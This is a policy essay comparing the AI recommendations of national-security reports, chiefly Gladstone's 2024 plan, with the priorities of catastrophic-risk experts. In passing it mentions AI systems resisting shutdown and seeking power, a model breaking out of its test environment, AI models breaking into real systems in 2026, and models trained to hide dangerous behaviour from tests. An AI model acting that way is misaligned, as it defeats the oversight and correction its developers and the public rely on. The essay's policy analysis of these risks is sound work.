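# National-security recommendations on frontier AI compared with the priorities of catastrophic-risk experts

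## The two groups of advisers and the measures they argue about

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Two communities advise governments on what to do about it. The national-security community consists of defence and foreign-policy think tanks, commissions, contractors, and serving or former officials. The other community studies catastrophic risk, the chance that AI will cause harm on the scale of mass death or worse. The two make many of the same recommendations but disagree about some others, such as requiring developers to hold a government licence or pausing development. There is also disagreement within each community.

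### Who the advisers are

A security-oriented report recommends AI policy mainly on grounds of national security. Harris, Harris and Beall (2024) wrote an early one, *Defense in Depth*, an action plan that their company, Gladstone AI, prepared for the US State Department. In another, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025), a Washington defence think tank, urged the Trump administration to "promote and protect" American dominance in AI, with advice that ranged from cutting regulatory barriers to speeding up the military's use of the technology. This group of advisers also includes the people who have to act on such advice. In *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 practitioners for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. About 87 percent of them serve or have served in the US government, and they include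 retired generals and National Security Council senior directors.

A safety expert is a researcher or practitioner who works to reduce severe harm from advanced AI. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, are among the most pessimistic. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, and think that AI development on its present course will probably end in catastrophe. They favour an internationally coordinated halt. Many other safety experts are closer to the industry. When Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, asked 51 leading experts what AI companies should do, about half of those who answered worked at such companies.

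Some people and institutions belong to both groups. Jason Matheny of RAND, the defence research organisation, is a named respondent to the survey by Schuett and colleagues. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, supported the practitioner survey as a partner. Harris and colleagues consulted AI safety organisations while writing for the State Department. But Mariami Tkeshelashvili said in the Institute for Security and Technology's *IST launches the AI Risk Barometer project* (2025) that security leaders and AI researchers "aren't speaking the same language" about the risks.

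An adviser's vocabulary is a poor guide to which group the adviser belongs to. When the White House invited suggestions for an AI Action Plan in February 2025, organisations of all kinds worded their replies to suit the administration. The Future of Life Institute (2025) asked for mandatory off-switches and steps to prevent uncontrollable AI, which are standard safety demands, but presented them as a way of protecting the presidency from loss of control. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS, 2025) wanted the United States to keep its strategic advantage over foreign adversaries and the government to manage the disruption that more advanced AI might bring at home. The Institute for Progress (IFP), another think tank, supported both American open-source AI and stricter enforcement of export controls. An adviser's reasons for a measure are a better guide to the adviser's group than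 the measure itself.

### Weights, chips and thresholds

Developers train a frontier model by having a computer process enormous quantities of text and other data and adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs improve. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) classes weights among a model's parameters, the numerical components that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Weights matter for policy because they are a file, and anyone with a copy can run the model or alter it, for instance by training away its refusal to help with weapons. Most leading American companies keep their weights private and sell access to their models over the internet. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, and its developer cannot recall the copies.

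Training on this scale takes many thousands of specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units, running together in data centres. Many proposals for controlling AI begin with these chips because a government can count them and stop them at a border, which it cannot easily do with ideas or software. A model's training compute is the total amount of calculation used to train it, measured in floating point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic.

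A compute threshold is a number of FLOP above which rules apply to a model. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers whose models took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, while the American AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025 set its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶. A fixed threshold covers more models every year as computing gets cheaper. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimated that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU threshold by the end of 2028. Compute is also a crude proxy for danger, so *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends it only as a first filter. Under that approach, a model over the threshold triggers notification and closer study, and the results are used to choose appropriate precautions.

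The filter can also miss models it is meant to catch. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called this very bad news for international agreements that depend on watching large computing clusters, because a cluster too small to attract attention might soon be enough to train such models. Another user replied that Anthropic's largest models may still exceed 10²⁶ FLOP. Kaplan was discussing a different measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model compresses text after the first stage of its training. It tracks what the model has learned instead of how much compute the training used, but it doesn't account for the second stage,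 reinforcement learning, in which the model learns to solve science problems and write code.

### The nine measures

Nine measures cover most of the argument between the two groups.

| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Weight security | Steps that keep thieves, including foreign intelligence services, from copying a model's weights | Requiring two people to approve any access to the weights |
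| Chip export controls | Rules that require government permission to send AI chips, or the equipment for making them, abroad | The interim supply-chain controls that Harris and colleagues propose |
| Pre-release testing | Checking a model for dangerous abilities before the public can use it | An outside auditor tries to get help with a biological weapon from the model |
| Incident reporting | Recording and sharing cases in which an AI system failed or someone misused it | A developer tells a government agency that a model broke out of its test environment |
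| Licensing | A rule that a developer must have government permission before training or releasing a model | The new US regulator with licensing powers that Harris and colleagues propose |
| Limits on open weights | Laws or company policies against publishing the weights of dangerous models | A developer withholds the weights unless it can show that release is safe |
| Caps or pauses | A ceiling on the size or ability of new models, or a stop to their development | The "common limits" for AI companies that Kaplan discusses |
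| International agreements | Commitments between states on how they will develop or restrict AI | A treaty with an agency to check that its members comply |
| Public funding of safety research | Government money for work on making AI systems reliable, secure and controllable | The research "moonshots" on reliability and security that IFP wants |

Some of these measures depend on each other. Securing a model's weights achieves nothing if its developer publishes them. Testing produces information, and licensing adds the power to refuse permission. A government can require tests for years without ever gaining that power. A company can adopt a cap alone. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies each commit not to cross a given limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough, and Kaplan was responding to this proposal. The halt that Barnett and Scher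 favour requires states to act together. They want governments to build a technical, legal and institutional "Off Switch" in advance, so that a halt is possible if the political will ever emerges. Compute thresholds are not among the nine measures because they only determine which models a rule covers.

### Two starting questions and one stolen model

Security writers start by asking how a state can stay safe from its adversaries. Safety experts ask how anyone can avoid a disaster, including disasters that their own country's companies or government might cause. The main one is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system.

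Suppose that a foreign intelligence service copies the weights of an American company's newest model. A security official would see this as a transfer of power. The rival has avoided the cost of a training run, has gained in a day what export controls were supposed to delay for years, and can use the model against American networks. People in this field treat the threat as real. In its *IST Statement on President Trump’s AI Action Plan and Related Executive Orders*, the Institute for Security and Technology warned that most frontier companies were unprepared for the most capable states, and pointed to its own task force on the problem.

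A safety expert would be alarmed by the theft of a model's weights even if the thief were an ally. The developer could not monitor or switch off the stolen copy, and whoever held it might remove its safeguards or extend its abilities without testing. If the developer had planned to pause and study the model, the pause would not bind the thief, and having a competitor close behind would be a reason to cut the study short. So the safety expert and the national-security adviser both recommend better weight security. Harris and colleagues present both concerns together, warning that thieves could turn American AI systems against the United States and that the companies could lose control of systems they still possess.

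A state that protects its model weights from theft and stays ahead of its rivals has dealt with much of what concerns national-security advisers, but little of what concerns catastrophic-risk experts. Barnett and Scher illustrate this with a scenario in which the US government races to build advanced AI and takes control of its development worldwide. They rate the risk of misuse in that scenario as low, since few others would have the technology, and the risk of losing control of it as high. These ratings are the judgement of two researchers who openly favour a halt, and a security writer could reasonably reply that a country that falls behind would have no say in how anyone else's AI is controlled.

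### Lists, scores and rankings

The two groups' priorities are hard to compare directly because the evidence comes in different forms. Security-oriented reports mostly give lists. In *Defense in Depth*, Harris and colleagues arrange their recommendations in five lines of effort, from interim safeguards to international law. The order is largely chronological, with export controls early because they allow time for the other measures. It doesn't show which measure they would keep if they could have only one. A report is good evidence of what its writers want and why, but weak evidence of what the security community wants, and weaker still of what the client wants; *Defense in Depth* carries a notice that its views are not those of the State Department. Omissions are also hard to interpret. An adviser may leave out licensing because they oppose it, or because the administration would stop reading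 if they included it.

The best-known survey of safety experts, by Schuett and colleagues, measures agreement with 50 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The average across all statements was 1.39, the lowest for any single statement was 0.4, and only 4.5 percent of the ratings expressed disagreement. Respondents could agree with every statement without having to choose between them. Protecting against espionage and pausing development when a model shows sufficiently dangerous abilities both scored 1.6. These are very different things to ask of a company, and a government cannot tell from the scores which to pursue first. Schuett and colleagues suspect that abstract wording raised the level of agreement. They did not ask for reasons or specify dates, so one respondent may have been thinking of next year and another of the period just before human-level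 AI.

The mismatch over who should act matters more. Every statement in that survey is about what companies should do, whereas security reports address governments. None of the 50 statements covers chip export controls, international agreements or public research funding, which are beyond a company's power. The closest statements to licensing are that companies should register large training runs with a state body, which scored 1.1, and that they should notify a state body before releasing a powerful model, which scored 0.9. Both scores are well below the average. Schuett and colleagues guess that respondents to the first statement were unsure which state body would be appropriate. Agreeing that a company should do something also doesn't imply agreeing that the law should require it.

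*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) comes closer to what a government needs because it reports how effective and technically feasible 76 experts thought each measure would be. But the experts' fields ranged from AI safety to discrimination and bias, so the results do not reflect the views of catastrophic-risk experts alone.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked practitioners for their top three threats, and gave three points for a first place, two for a second, one for a third and nothing for the rest. Because respondents had to choose, the scores show priorities that an agreement scale would hide, since people can agree with an item without thinking it urgent. But an item that every respondent would have placed fourth scores zero, so a low rank doesn't indicate opposition.

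None of these groups is a random sample of its community. Schuett and colleagues picked 92 experts they considered leading, and 51 replied. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues sent 350 invitations through professional networks and by word of mouth, and 111 people, all based in the United States, completed the survey. The researchers acknowledge that people already interested in AI risk may be overrepresented. The safety experts answered in the spring of 2023. The practitioners answered between 30 April and 15 July 2026, after three years of rapid progress but shortly before a series of incidents came to light in which AI models had broken into real systems.

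Open letters and laws fill some of the gaps. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 researchers and engineers at frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development. The signatures show how many people accepted one text, but there is no record of how many declined to sign. A law shows what a government was prepared to do, but when both groups had asked for the same measure, it rarely shows which group's argument persuaded the government.

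## What the 2024 Gladstone assessment recommended

*Defense in Depth*, the action plan that Harris and colleagues wrote for the State Department, focused on security but included much of what a safety expert would recommend. It proposed an agency with the power to license frontier models, a legal limit on the compute used to train them, and a ban on publishing the weights of powerful models. A year later, two of its three authors were planning a national project to build superintelligence before China does.

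### The commission

Jeremie and Edouard Harris, brothers who had run an AI start-up, began briefing American officials on AI risk in 2021. According to TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*, many officials agreed the risks were serious but said another department should deal with them. Late that year the brothers found a willing audience in the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, which handles chemical, biological and nuclear dangers. In October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT, the bureau invited bids for a report to help it decide whether to add AI to the risks it monitors. Gladstone, a company of four people, won the $250,000 contract and delivered a 247-page report on 26 February 2024. The State Department did not tell TIME what it had decided.

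The work took thirteen months. Harris and colleagues consulted more than 200 people, including American, British and Canadian officials, cloud providers, security specialists and contacts at the frontier companies. Jeremie Harris said in *Avoiding extinction*, a GZERO Media interview, that they had sought out sceptics about AI risk as well as worried researchers. Specialists in weapons of mass destruction from across the US government also attended workshops and looked for flaws in the recommendations. The nonproliferation background probably shaped the recommendations, since several have counterparts in nuclear policy.

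### Five lines of effort

The first line of effort covers what the executive branch could do within one to three years. An AI Observatory would track frontier AI development and keep the government up to date on it. An interagency AI Safety Task Force would oversee interim safety and security rules for developers. Controls on the AI supply chain would begin at the same time.

Under the second, government officials would receive training, write contingency plans for particular scenarios and agree on "indications and warnings", the signs that an AI incident may be coming. Under the third, the government would develop standards and fund technical safety research, including work on alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. Gladstone wanted methods that would still work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which it meant AI that can outperform humans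 in every economically and strategically relevant domain.

The fourth would require Congress to create the Frontier AI Systems Administration (FAISA), an agency that could write rules and license the development and deployment of models. Congress would also make developers liable, under civil and criminal law, for some of the harm their systems cause. FAISA's emergency powers would range from suspending a licence to declaring a general moratorium, and companies could sue for their losses if the emergency turned out not to justify the order.

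The fifth line of effort extends these rules abroad. An International AI Agency would check that countries followed them, and the United States and its allies would form an AI Supply Chain Control Regime to limit the spread of advanced AI technology. These two proposals are hard to combine, because a treaty on frontier AI would not achieve much unless China signed it, and China has little reason to sign if the other signatories are denying it chips. Gladstone offered few suggestions for resolving this.

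### Defence in depth and breakout time

The plan takes its title from the principle that several overlapping controls are safer than one strong one. If thieves copied the weights of an American model, export controls would limit the chips they had to run and improve it, the AI Observatory might notice their activity, and officials would have a contingency plan ready. If three such barriers each fail independently one time in ten, all three will fail together one time in a thousand.

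The plan's licensing, export controls and treaty monitoring all rest on the assumption that dangerous models need a great deal of computing power. If that stops being true, all three weaken at once.

Harris and colleagues use "breakout time" to decide how strict the controls should be. They adapt the term from nuclear policy, where it means the time a country would need to produce enough material for a bomb, and use it for the time an actor would need to train a model from scratch that matches the current state of the art. The contingency planners first work out how much warning they need. The regulator then sets limits that would keep breakout time at least that long, even under worst-case assumptions about what an actor could obtain. The plan's example is a regime under which training the equivalent of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, would take 18 months.

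A rough calculation shows how demanding this is. GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, according to an outside estimate that draws on work by the research group Epoch AI. Spread over 18 months, that is about 4.4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. Nvidia rates its H100, a leading AI chip when the plan appeared, at roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. If a training run achieves 40 percent of that speed, about 1,100 chips could finish the training in that time. The regulator would therefore have to keep every unlicensed group below that number, when a large technology company was buying hundreds of thousands of H100s.

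### The example tiers

To show how licensing could work, Gladstone sorted models into four tiers by training compute.

| Tier | Example range (FLOP) | Main consequence for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 10²³ | Free to train the model and publish its weights |
| 2 | 10²³ to 10²⁴ | Must check the model's score on a standard test, which can move it into tier 3 |
| 3 | 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ | Needs government permission, and must protect the weights and not publish them |
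| 4 | Above 10²⁵ | May not train the model at all |

A model moves up to tier 2 if it scores 70 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of academic and professional subjects. Tier 3 exists because the theft or release of such a model's weights would be irreversible and could endanger national security. Tier 4 exists because Gladstone thought developers might lose control of models of that size. TIME reported that the agency could raise the ceiling as evidence of safety accumulated, or lower it if existing models turned out to have dangerous abilities.

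These numbers attracted more criticism than anything else in the plan. TIME described the example ceiling as just above the compute used for GPT-4 and Google's Gemini, but 10²⁵ FLOP is less than half of the outside estimate for GPT-4. If that estimate is right, the law would have banned training a model like GPT-4, which had already been on sale for a year. Gladstone replied that every figure was an illustration of how a regulator could calculate a consistent set of thresholds, and that any specific number was likely to be out of date within months.

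The executive summary supports this reply, since it recommends that regulators set their own thresholds. But readers can't weigh the plan's benefits against its drawbacks without knowing which threshold Gladstone would choose. A ceiling at 10²⁵ FLOP would have stopped frontier development in 2024, whereas one at 10²⁸ would have affected nobody for years.

### GPT-4 three years later

Fixed thresholds also become less effective as developers learn to do more with less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer could match GPT-4 with 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP after one year (tier 3), 5.8 × 10²³ after two (tier 2), and 9.7 × 10²² after three, just under the floor of tier 2. Anyone could then develop an ability that the law had once prohibited, without having to test the model. The MMLU rule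 would help in the second year, because GPT-4 scored well above 70 percent, but developers using less than 10²³ FLOP wouldn't have to run the test.

The rate is uncertain. If efficiency improved only threefold a year, the same decline would take nearly five years. Either way, a regulator who wanted to keep controlling the same level of ability would have to keep lowering the threshold, and each cut would bring in smaller companies and eventually universities. Legislatures find it much easier to relax a limit than to extend it to people it didn't previously cover. A legal limit on compute would also give developers a new reason to improve efficiency, which would make the limit obsolete sooner.

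Kaplan's statement of December 2026 suggests that this has already happened at the frontier. He wrote that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent growth in model capabilities, and disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶, which in 2024 looked like the realistic alternative to Gladstone's numbers. That threshold would have missed most of these models. Gladstone's ceiling of 10²⁵ might have caught them, but it would also have banned GPT-4.

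Harris and colleagues warned, in a passage quoted by TIME, that it "could ultimately become impractical" to contain advanced AI by controlling compute. They suggested that the new agency might explore blocking the publication of research that makes algorithms more efficient, but conceded that this could harm American industry and might prove unworkable. They had no better answer, and gains in algorithmic efficiency still weaken compute thresholds.

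### The evidence from the interviews

Much of the concern in the plan comes from private conversations with employees of frontier companies. TIME's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* describes several of these conversations. One person thought their company was lax about safety because it didn't want to slow down. Another said their company expected to build an AGI soon but had no adequate way to contain it. The people and their companies are unnamed.

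Anonymity is understandable, since an employee who speaks out may lose any influence over what the company does next. But Gladstone didn't say how many of its 200 contacts held each view, and it chose which quotations to print. Jeremie Harris told TIME that the project had become "a de-facto clearing house" for researchers who doubted that their companies would avoid catastrophe, which suggests that such people were especially likely to come forward. The interviews are good evidence that these worries existed inside the companies, but not of how common they were.

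The plan's numbers are weaker still. Gladstone asked some of its technical contacts for the chance that AI would have "global and irreversible effects" during 2024, and their answers ranged from 4 to 20 percent. Harris said on social media that only five to ten people had answered (Krietzberg, 2024, *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report*). The question was also vague, because a close election decided by AI-generated propaganda might count as a global and irreversible effect.

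On loss of control, Gladstone concedes in the plan that there was no direct evidence of whether a future AGI would behave dangerously or safely. The plan relied on theory and experiments with weaker systems. The break-ins by AI models in 2026 are a kind of evidence that Gladstone did not have.

Some of the plan's arguments don't depend on the interviews. For example, the plan advises regulators not to rely heavily on testing, and TIME reports that an unnamed expert accused an unnamed company of gaming its tests. Even if that accusation were false, a company that knows the questions in advance could still train a model to pass, and it is easier to teach a model to hide a dangerous behaviour than to remove the behaviour. Tests also can't prove that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because the testers may have failed to bring it out.

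### Objections and replies

Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told TIME that the US government was extremely unlikely to outlaw large training runs without "some kind of exogenous shock". The government was then asking for more transparency above a threshold, and later governments have mostly not required licenses either. Allen also doubted that a ban on open weights would work, because open-source developers could move to Europe. Edouard Harris said that once the weights of a dangerous model are out, "all you can do is just take the damage", and that Gladstone had spent a long time looking for alternatives to the ban.

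Another objection was that licensing would let other countries take the lead in AI. Gladstone replied that its rules would not affect most American AI work, and that better security would help the United States compete by making its models harder to steal. It accepted that the few companies at the frontier would move more slowly. Its claim that most work would be unaffected depends on the thresholds. The claim would have been convincing at 10²⁶ FLOP, but at the example figures the rules would have covered every leading model of the day.

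Other critics thought the plan relied too much on authority. The plan notes that the leading companies expect AGI within a few years and argues that the people building these systems are best placed to know, though it admits that the companies may have reason to exaggerate. David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, told Krietzberg that there was "a lot of hype" about AI and that AGI was still a long way off. He nevertheless liked the five lines of effort and the proposal to secure the supply chain. Parts of the plan do not depend on its forecasts, since a government might want companies to guard their models better even if AGI were decades away.

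### How close the plan is to the safety experts

The plan addresses all nine measures that the two groups argue about. It makes firm recommendations on weight security, chip export controls, licensing, open weights, caps, international agreements and research funding. Its recommendations on testing are more cautious, and those on incidents mainly cover the government's own readiness to respond. The plan's support for licensing and a legal cap distinguishes it from security advice such as that of CNAS, which wanted fewer regulatory barriers.

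The experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues favoured a pause once a model shows dangerous abilities. Gladstone also went further than this, recommending that the law stop companies in advance, based on compute alone. Jeremie Harris told VentureBeat that a "full stop on AI progress" was unrealistic, which sets his position apart from Barnett and Scher's. But a ceiling at 10²⁵ FLOP would have worked much like a pause in frontier training while it lasted.

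This similarity is only weak evidence that the two communities reached the same conclusions independently, because Gladstone consulted AI safety organisations and took its argument about loss of control from their research. That argument is that a capable system with almost any goal has reason to seek power and to resist being switched off. The plan does show that someone can argue for most of the safety experts' measures in national-security terms and present that case to a security bureau.

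### The 2025 plan for a superintelligence project

Harris and Harris (2025) spent another year researching *America's Superintelligence Project* and interviewed more than 100 specialists, including special forces operators, former intelligence officers, data centre builders and researchers at the leading AI companies. They asked how the United States could build and secure superintelligence, meaning AI that is significantly more capable than humans at all tasks.

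Harris and Harris argue that the United States has no lead to lose until it secures its AI companies, because Chinese spies can steal each advance before the American government learns of it. According to company insiders, foreign states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. The public cases they cite include attempts to trick OpenAI employees into giving hackers access, a Google engineer's theft of trade secrets and the theft of a Microsoft encryption key. These cases show that the spying is real, but none is a theft of weights. The evidence on sabotage is more specific. After touring a data centre, a special forces operator estimated that an attack costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key component, and the centre's head of security said repairs would take at least six months.

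The most striking change is in Gladstone's advice on other countries. In 2024 Gladstone warned that competition between states could set off an AGI arms race, and proposed a treaty to prevent one. In 2025 it wrote that "the race to superintelligence is already on" and that no national security professional it had spoken to took cooperation with China or Russia seriously. It wanted the United States to secure its own companies, develop superintelligence under control, and slow China's progress with offensive operations from the start. It said an agreement would have to wait for tamper-proof chips that could verify compliance without trust, and that those were years away.

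They also came to favour stricter export controls. They wanted to replace lists of forbidden buyers with lists of approved ones, because Chinese firms could set up new subsidiaries faster than officials could list them. They criticised the AI Diffusion Framework for not counting orders of fewer than 1,700 advanced chips towards a country's cap. One such order could be enough to train a GPT-4 equivalent within 18 months, by the calculation above.

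Harris and Harris later proposed that the government supervise a partnership with the AI companies, probably through the Department of Energy, instead of relying mainly on a regulator to license private developers. The government would pay for the security, control and oversight that investors have little reason to fund. The plan keeps some of the caution of the 2024 assessment. Leaders responsible for strategy, security and control would each have to approve major decisions, a specialist in AI control would report directly to the head of the project, and the project would need the ability to halt development if the control problem looked too hard.

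Harris and Harris's fear of losing control of AI had, if anything, grown. They based their assessment on discussions with 12 current or former researchers at frontier companies, whose typical estimates of the chance of losing control of a superintelligence ran from 10 to 80 percent. These estimates can't be compared with the 2024 figures, which were for a different event in a single year. Harris and Harris found no noticeable difference between researchers with a financial interest in the companies and those without one, and took this as a sign that the concern was not a ploy to win favourable regulation. But with only 12 people, they could have missed quite a large difference.

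Harris and Harris saw a long lead as a safety measure because it would give the leader time to learn how to control what it was building. They admitted that if the project came close to superintelligence before it had the tools to control it, pressing on "could create more problems than it solves". Sabotaging Chinese projects could also provoke retaliation, though they argued that building a superintelligence would probably do so anyway. They hoped that better intelligence on Chinese progress would give the United States the option, which it did not then have, of not building superintelligence at all. The 2024 plan would have required restraint from American companies from the beginning and eventually from every country, whereas by 2025 they treated restraint as a choice the US government could make if it knew China was far enough behind.

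## What other security-oriented reports recommend

Gladstone's 2024 plan proposes a licensing agency and a ceiling on training compute. None of six other security-oriented documents published between 2021 and 2026 proposes either. They mostly recommend that the government understand AI better, keep American technology away from rivals, and use AI more, especially in the armed forces. Three of the six come from think tanks that have taken money from funders of AI safety work, so any agreement between these reports and catastrophic-risk experts may not be independent.

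### Who wrote them, and for whom

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in its defence authorisation act for 2019. Congress and the executive branch nominated the 15 members. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the Commission, and its members included senior figures from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. It worked more openly than any of the other groups, streaming about 15 hours of deliberations and posting more than 700 pages of drafts for comment.

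NSCAI's *Final Report*, published in March 2021, called for armed forces that were ready to use AI across their missions by 2025. It also recommended doubling non-defence research spending every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026, chipmaking at least two generations ahead of China's, and joint controls with allies on exports of chipmaking equipment. Most of its cautionary recommendations concerned weapons. It urged the United States to affirm that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same commitment from Russia and China, but it opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons. The executive summary doesn't mention licensing or model weights, but this is weak evidence of opposition because the report was finished 20 months before ChatGPT's release, when few people in Washington saw general-purpose models as a separate problem.

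Bill Drexel and Caleb Withers wrote CNAS's *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024) for national-security officials who had heard a lot about AI bias and human extinction but little about the dangers in between. They classify crises by how well a state can respond. A catastrophe requires the highest level of state response and is unmanageable at first, while an existential event would overwhelm every state. A financial meltdown can be a catastrophe under this definition even if nobody dies, so CNAS sets a lower threshold for catastrophe than most safety experts do.

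Drexel and Withers's primer synthesizes earlier research, and much of its content would be familiar to a safety expert, including loss of control and the effect of competition on safety. They consider China the most likely origin of an AI catastrophe because its government is pushing AI forward quickly, has handled past crises badly and censors news of accidents. Their five recommendations are milder than their analysis. They call for more precise language, study of AI in fields such as finance and nuclear command, better tests of what models can do, planning for AI disasters abroad, and international measures "where appropriate", but not for licensing or chip controls.

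Jim Mitre directs RAND's work on global and emerging risks. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, gave a Senate armed services subcommittee a short version of a paper he had written with his colleague Joel Predd. The problems are:

- A "wonder weapon" that gives its first owner a decisive advantage, such as a cyberattack that leaves the enemy unable to retaliate.
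- A slower shift in the balance of power, in which the country that adopts AI best gains more than the one that invents it first.
- Non-experts who can build dangerous weapons because an AI system explains each step.
- AI systems that act as independent agents and, in the extreme case, resist being switched off.
- Instability caused by the race itself, since a state might attack because it believes a rival is close to AGI, whether or not it is.

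A government can't solve these problems one at a time. Moving faster might help it get the wonder weapon first, but it would also frighten rivals and leave less time to learn how to control the technology. That may be why Mitre's advice is modest. In his recorded testimony, he asked officials to learn what the technology can do, let military operators experiment with it, and plan for contingencies such as loss of control or a Chinese breakthrough.

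The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. An executive order had given officials 180 days to write it. Its named authors were Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser; David Sacks, his AI adviser; and Marco Rubio, acting as national security adviser. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) noted at the time that the plan adopted many suggestions from the more than 10,000 responses to the administration's request for ideas.

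*US leadership in the age of AI* (2026) is the report of an Atlantic Council commission. Thirteen of the 19 commissioners work for technology companies, including Nvidia, AMD, Google, Meta and Anthropic, although the think tank's staff and contributors wrote the text. Two Republicans and two Democrats from Congress were honorary co-chairs. The commission recommended a federal framework of mandatory and voluntary standards, covering incident reporting among other things. It also recommended export controls "calibrated" to avoid harming American companies, more support for open models, and a national scorecard of AI competitiveness.

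CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI*, published in August 2026, is the most recent of the six reports. It assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists, and examines how the United States and China would behave. CNAS recommends that Washington open diplomatic channels with Beijing and track both the inputs to AGI and the performance of frontier systems. It also recommends a scenario exercise on when and how the United States might stop China from developing AGI, and preparations to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China develops it first.

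### The six documents against the nine measures

In the table below, "partly" marks a narrower or weaker version of a measure, such as planning for incidents without a duty to report them. "Against" marks advice in the opposite direction, and a dash means the measure is absent. The entries for the Commission and the two CNAS reports are based on their executive summaries, where writers usually put the advice they most want followed.

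| Measure | Gladstone (2024) | NSCAI (2021) | CNAS (2024) | Mitre (2025) | Action Plan (2025) | Atlantic Council (2026) | CNAS (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight security | Yes | Partly | – | – | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Chip export controls | Yes | Yes | – | – | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Pre-release testing | Partly | Partly | Partly | – | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Incident reporting | Partly | – | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | – |
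| Licensing | Yes | – | – | – | Against | – | – |
| Limits on open weights | Yes | – | – | – | Against | Against | – |
| Caps or pauses | Yes | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| International agreements | Yes | Partly | Partly | – | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Safety research funding | Yes | Yes | – | – | Yes | Yes | – |

Some of these codes are judgement calls. CNAS's 2026 advice to keep American resources and technology from helping China's AI could cover both chips and stolen weights, but the summary mentions neither. The Commission's testing proposals concern the military's own systems, and its protections against theft cover research in general. The Action Plan's "Yes" under testing is also generous, because the plan would not require developers to have a model tested before releasing it.

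The rows for licensing and caps are clearer. The other reports differ most from Gladstone on open weights, because the Action Plan and the Atlantic Council want more open models.

The Atlantic Council's reasons show how competition with China changed the security argument about openness. On OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, Chinese open-source models grew from 1.2 percent of use at the end of 2024 to 30 percent during 2025. The Council compares this to a country's dependence on foreign telecommunications equipment, and worries that companies that build on Chinese models will find it hard to switch. In 2024 Gladstone was worried about what an enemy could do with an American open model, but by 2026 the Council was at least as worried about everyone using a Chinese one. The Council recommended a framework for assessing the risks of open models but also wanted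 to reduce legal obstacles to publishing weights, and the two proposals could easily conflict.

### What the security reports usually want

Much of what security-oriented reports recommend falls outside the nine measures. Fewer than half of the Action Plan's 30 subsections relate to any of them.

The most common recommendation is to build expertise inside the government. The Commission proposed a digital service academy to train officials and a civilian reserve of technologists, calling the shortage of talent the greatest obstacle to military readiness for AI. Mitre's first recommendation was that officials understand what private companies are building. Five years after the Commission, the Atlantic Council made similar recommendations, including scholarships for graduate students who agree to work for the government, after what it called an exodus of AI talent from federal agencies. Safety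 experts also want more expertise in government, because a regulator that can't evaluate a model has to rely on what the developer says about it.

Recommendations for military adoption are nearly as common. The Commission thought that defending against AI-equipped enemies without using AI was "an invitation to disaster". The Action Plan would hand military tasks over to AI as quickly as practicable once they had been successfully automated, and would give the Pentagon priority access to computing power in a national emergency. The nine measures include nothing similar, and these proposals can work against some of them, since a military that depends on frontier models has a reason to oppose a pause.

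The Commission's summary covers chip factories at length but not the electricity that data centres need. Later reports give energy more space. Infrastructure is one of the three pillars of the Action Plan, which proposes federal land and exemptions from environmental review for data centres, and the Atlantic Council report has a chapter on energy.

Funding has also fallen far short of what these reports recommend. The Atlantic Council reported in 2026 that federal spending on AI research had levelled off at about $3.3 billion a year, roughly a tenth of the Commission's $32 billion target for that year, and endorsed the same target again. A task force had recommended $2.6 billion over six years for a national computing resource for researchers, but the resource was receiving about $30 million a year.

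Unlike security reports that favor faster AI development, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), another RAND paper, rejects both trying to win the AI race and trying to slow it. It recommends making the United States resilient enough to get through the AGI transition whatever course it takes, but it doesn't recommend licensing either.

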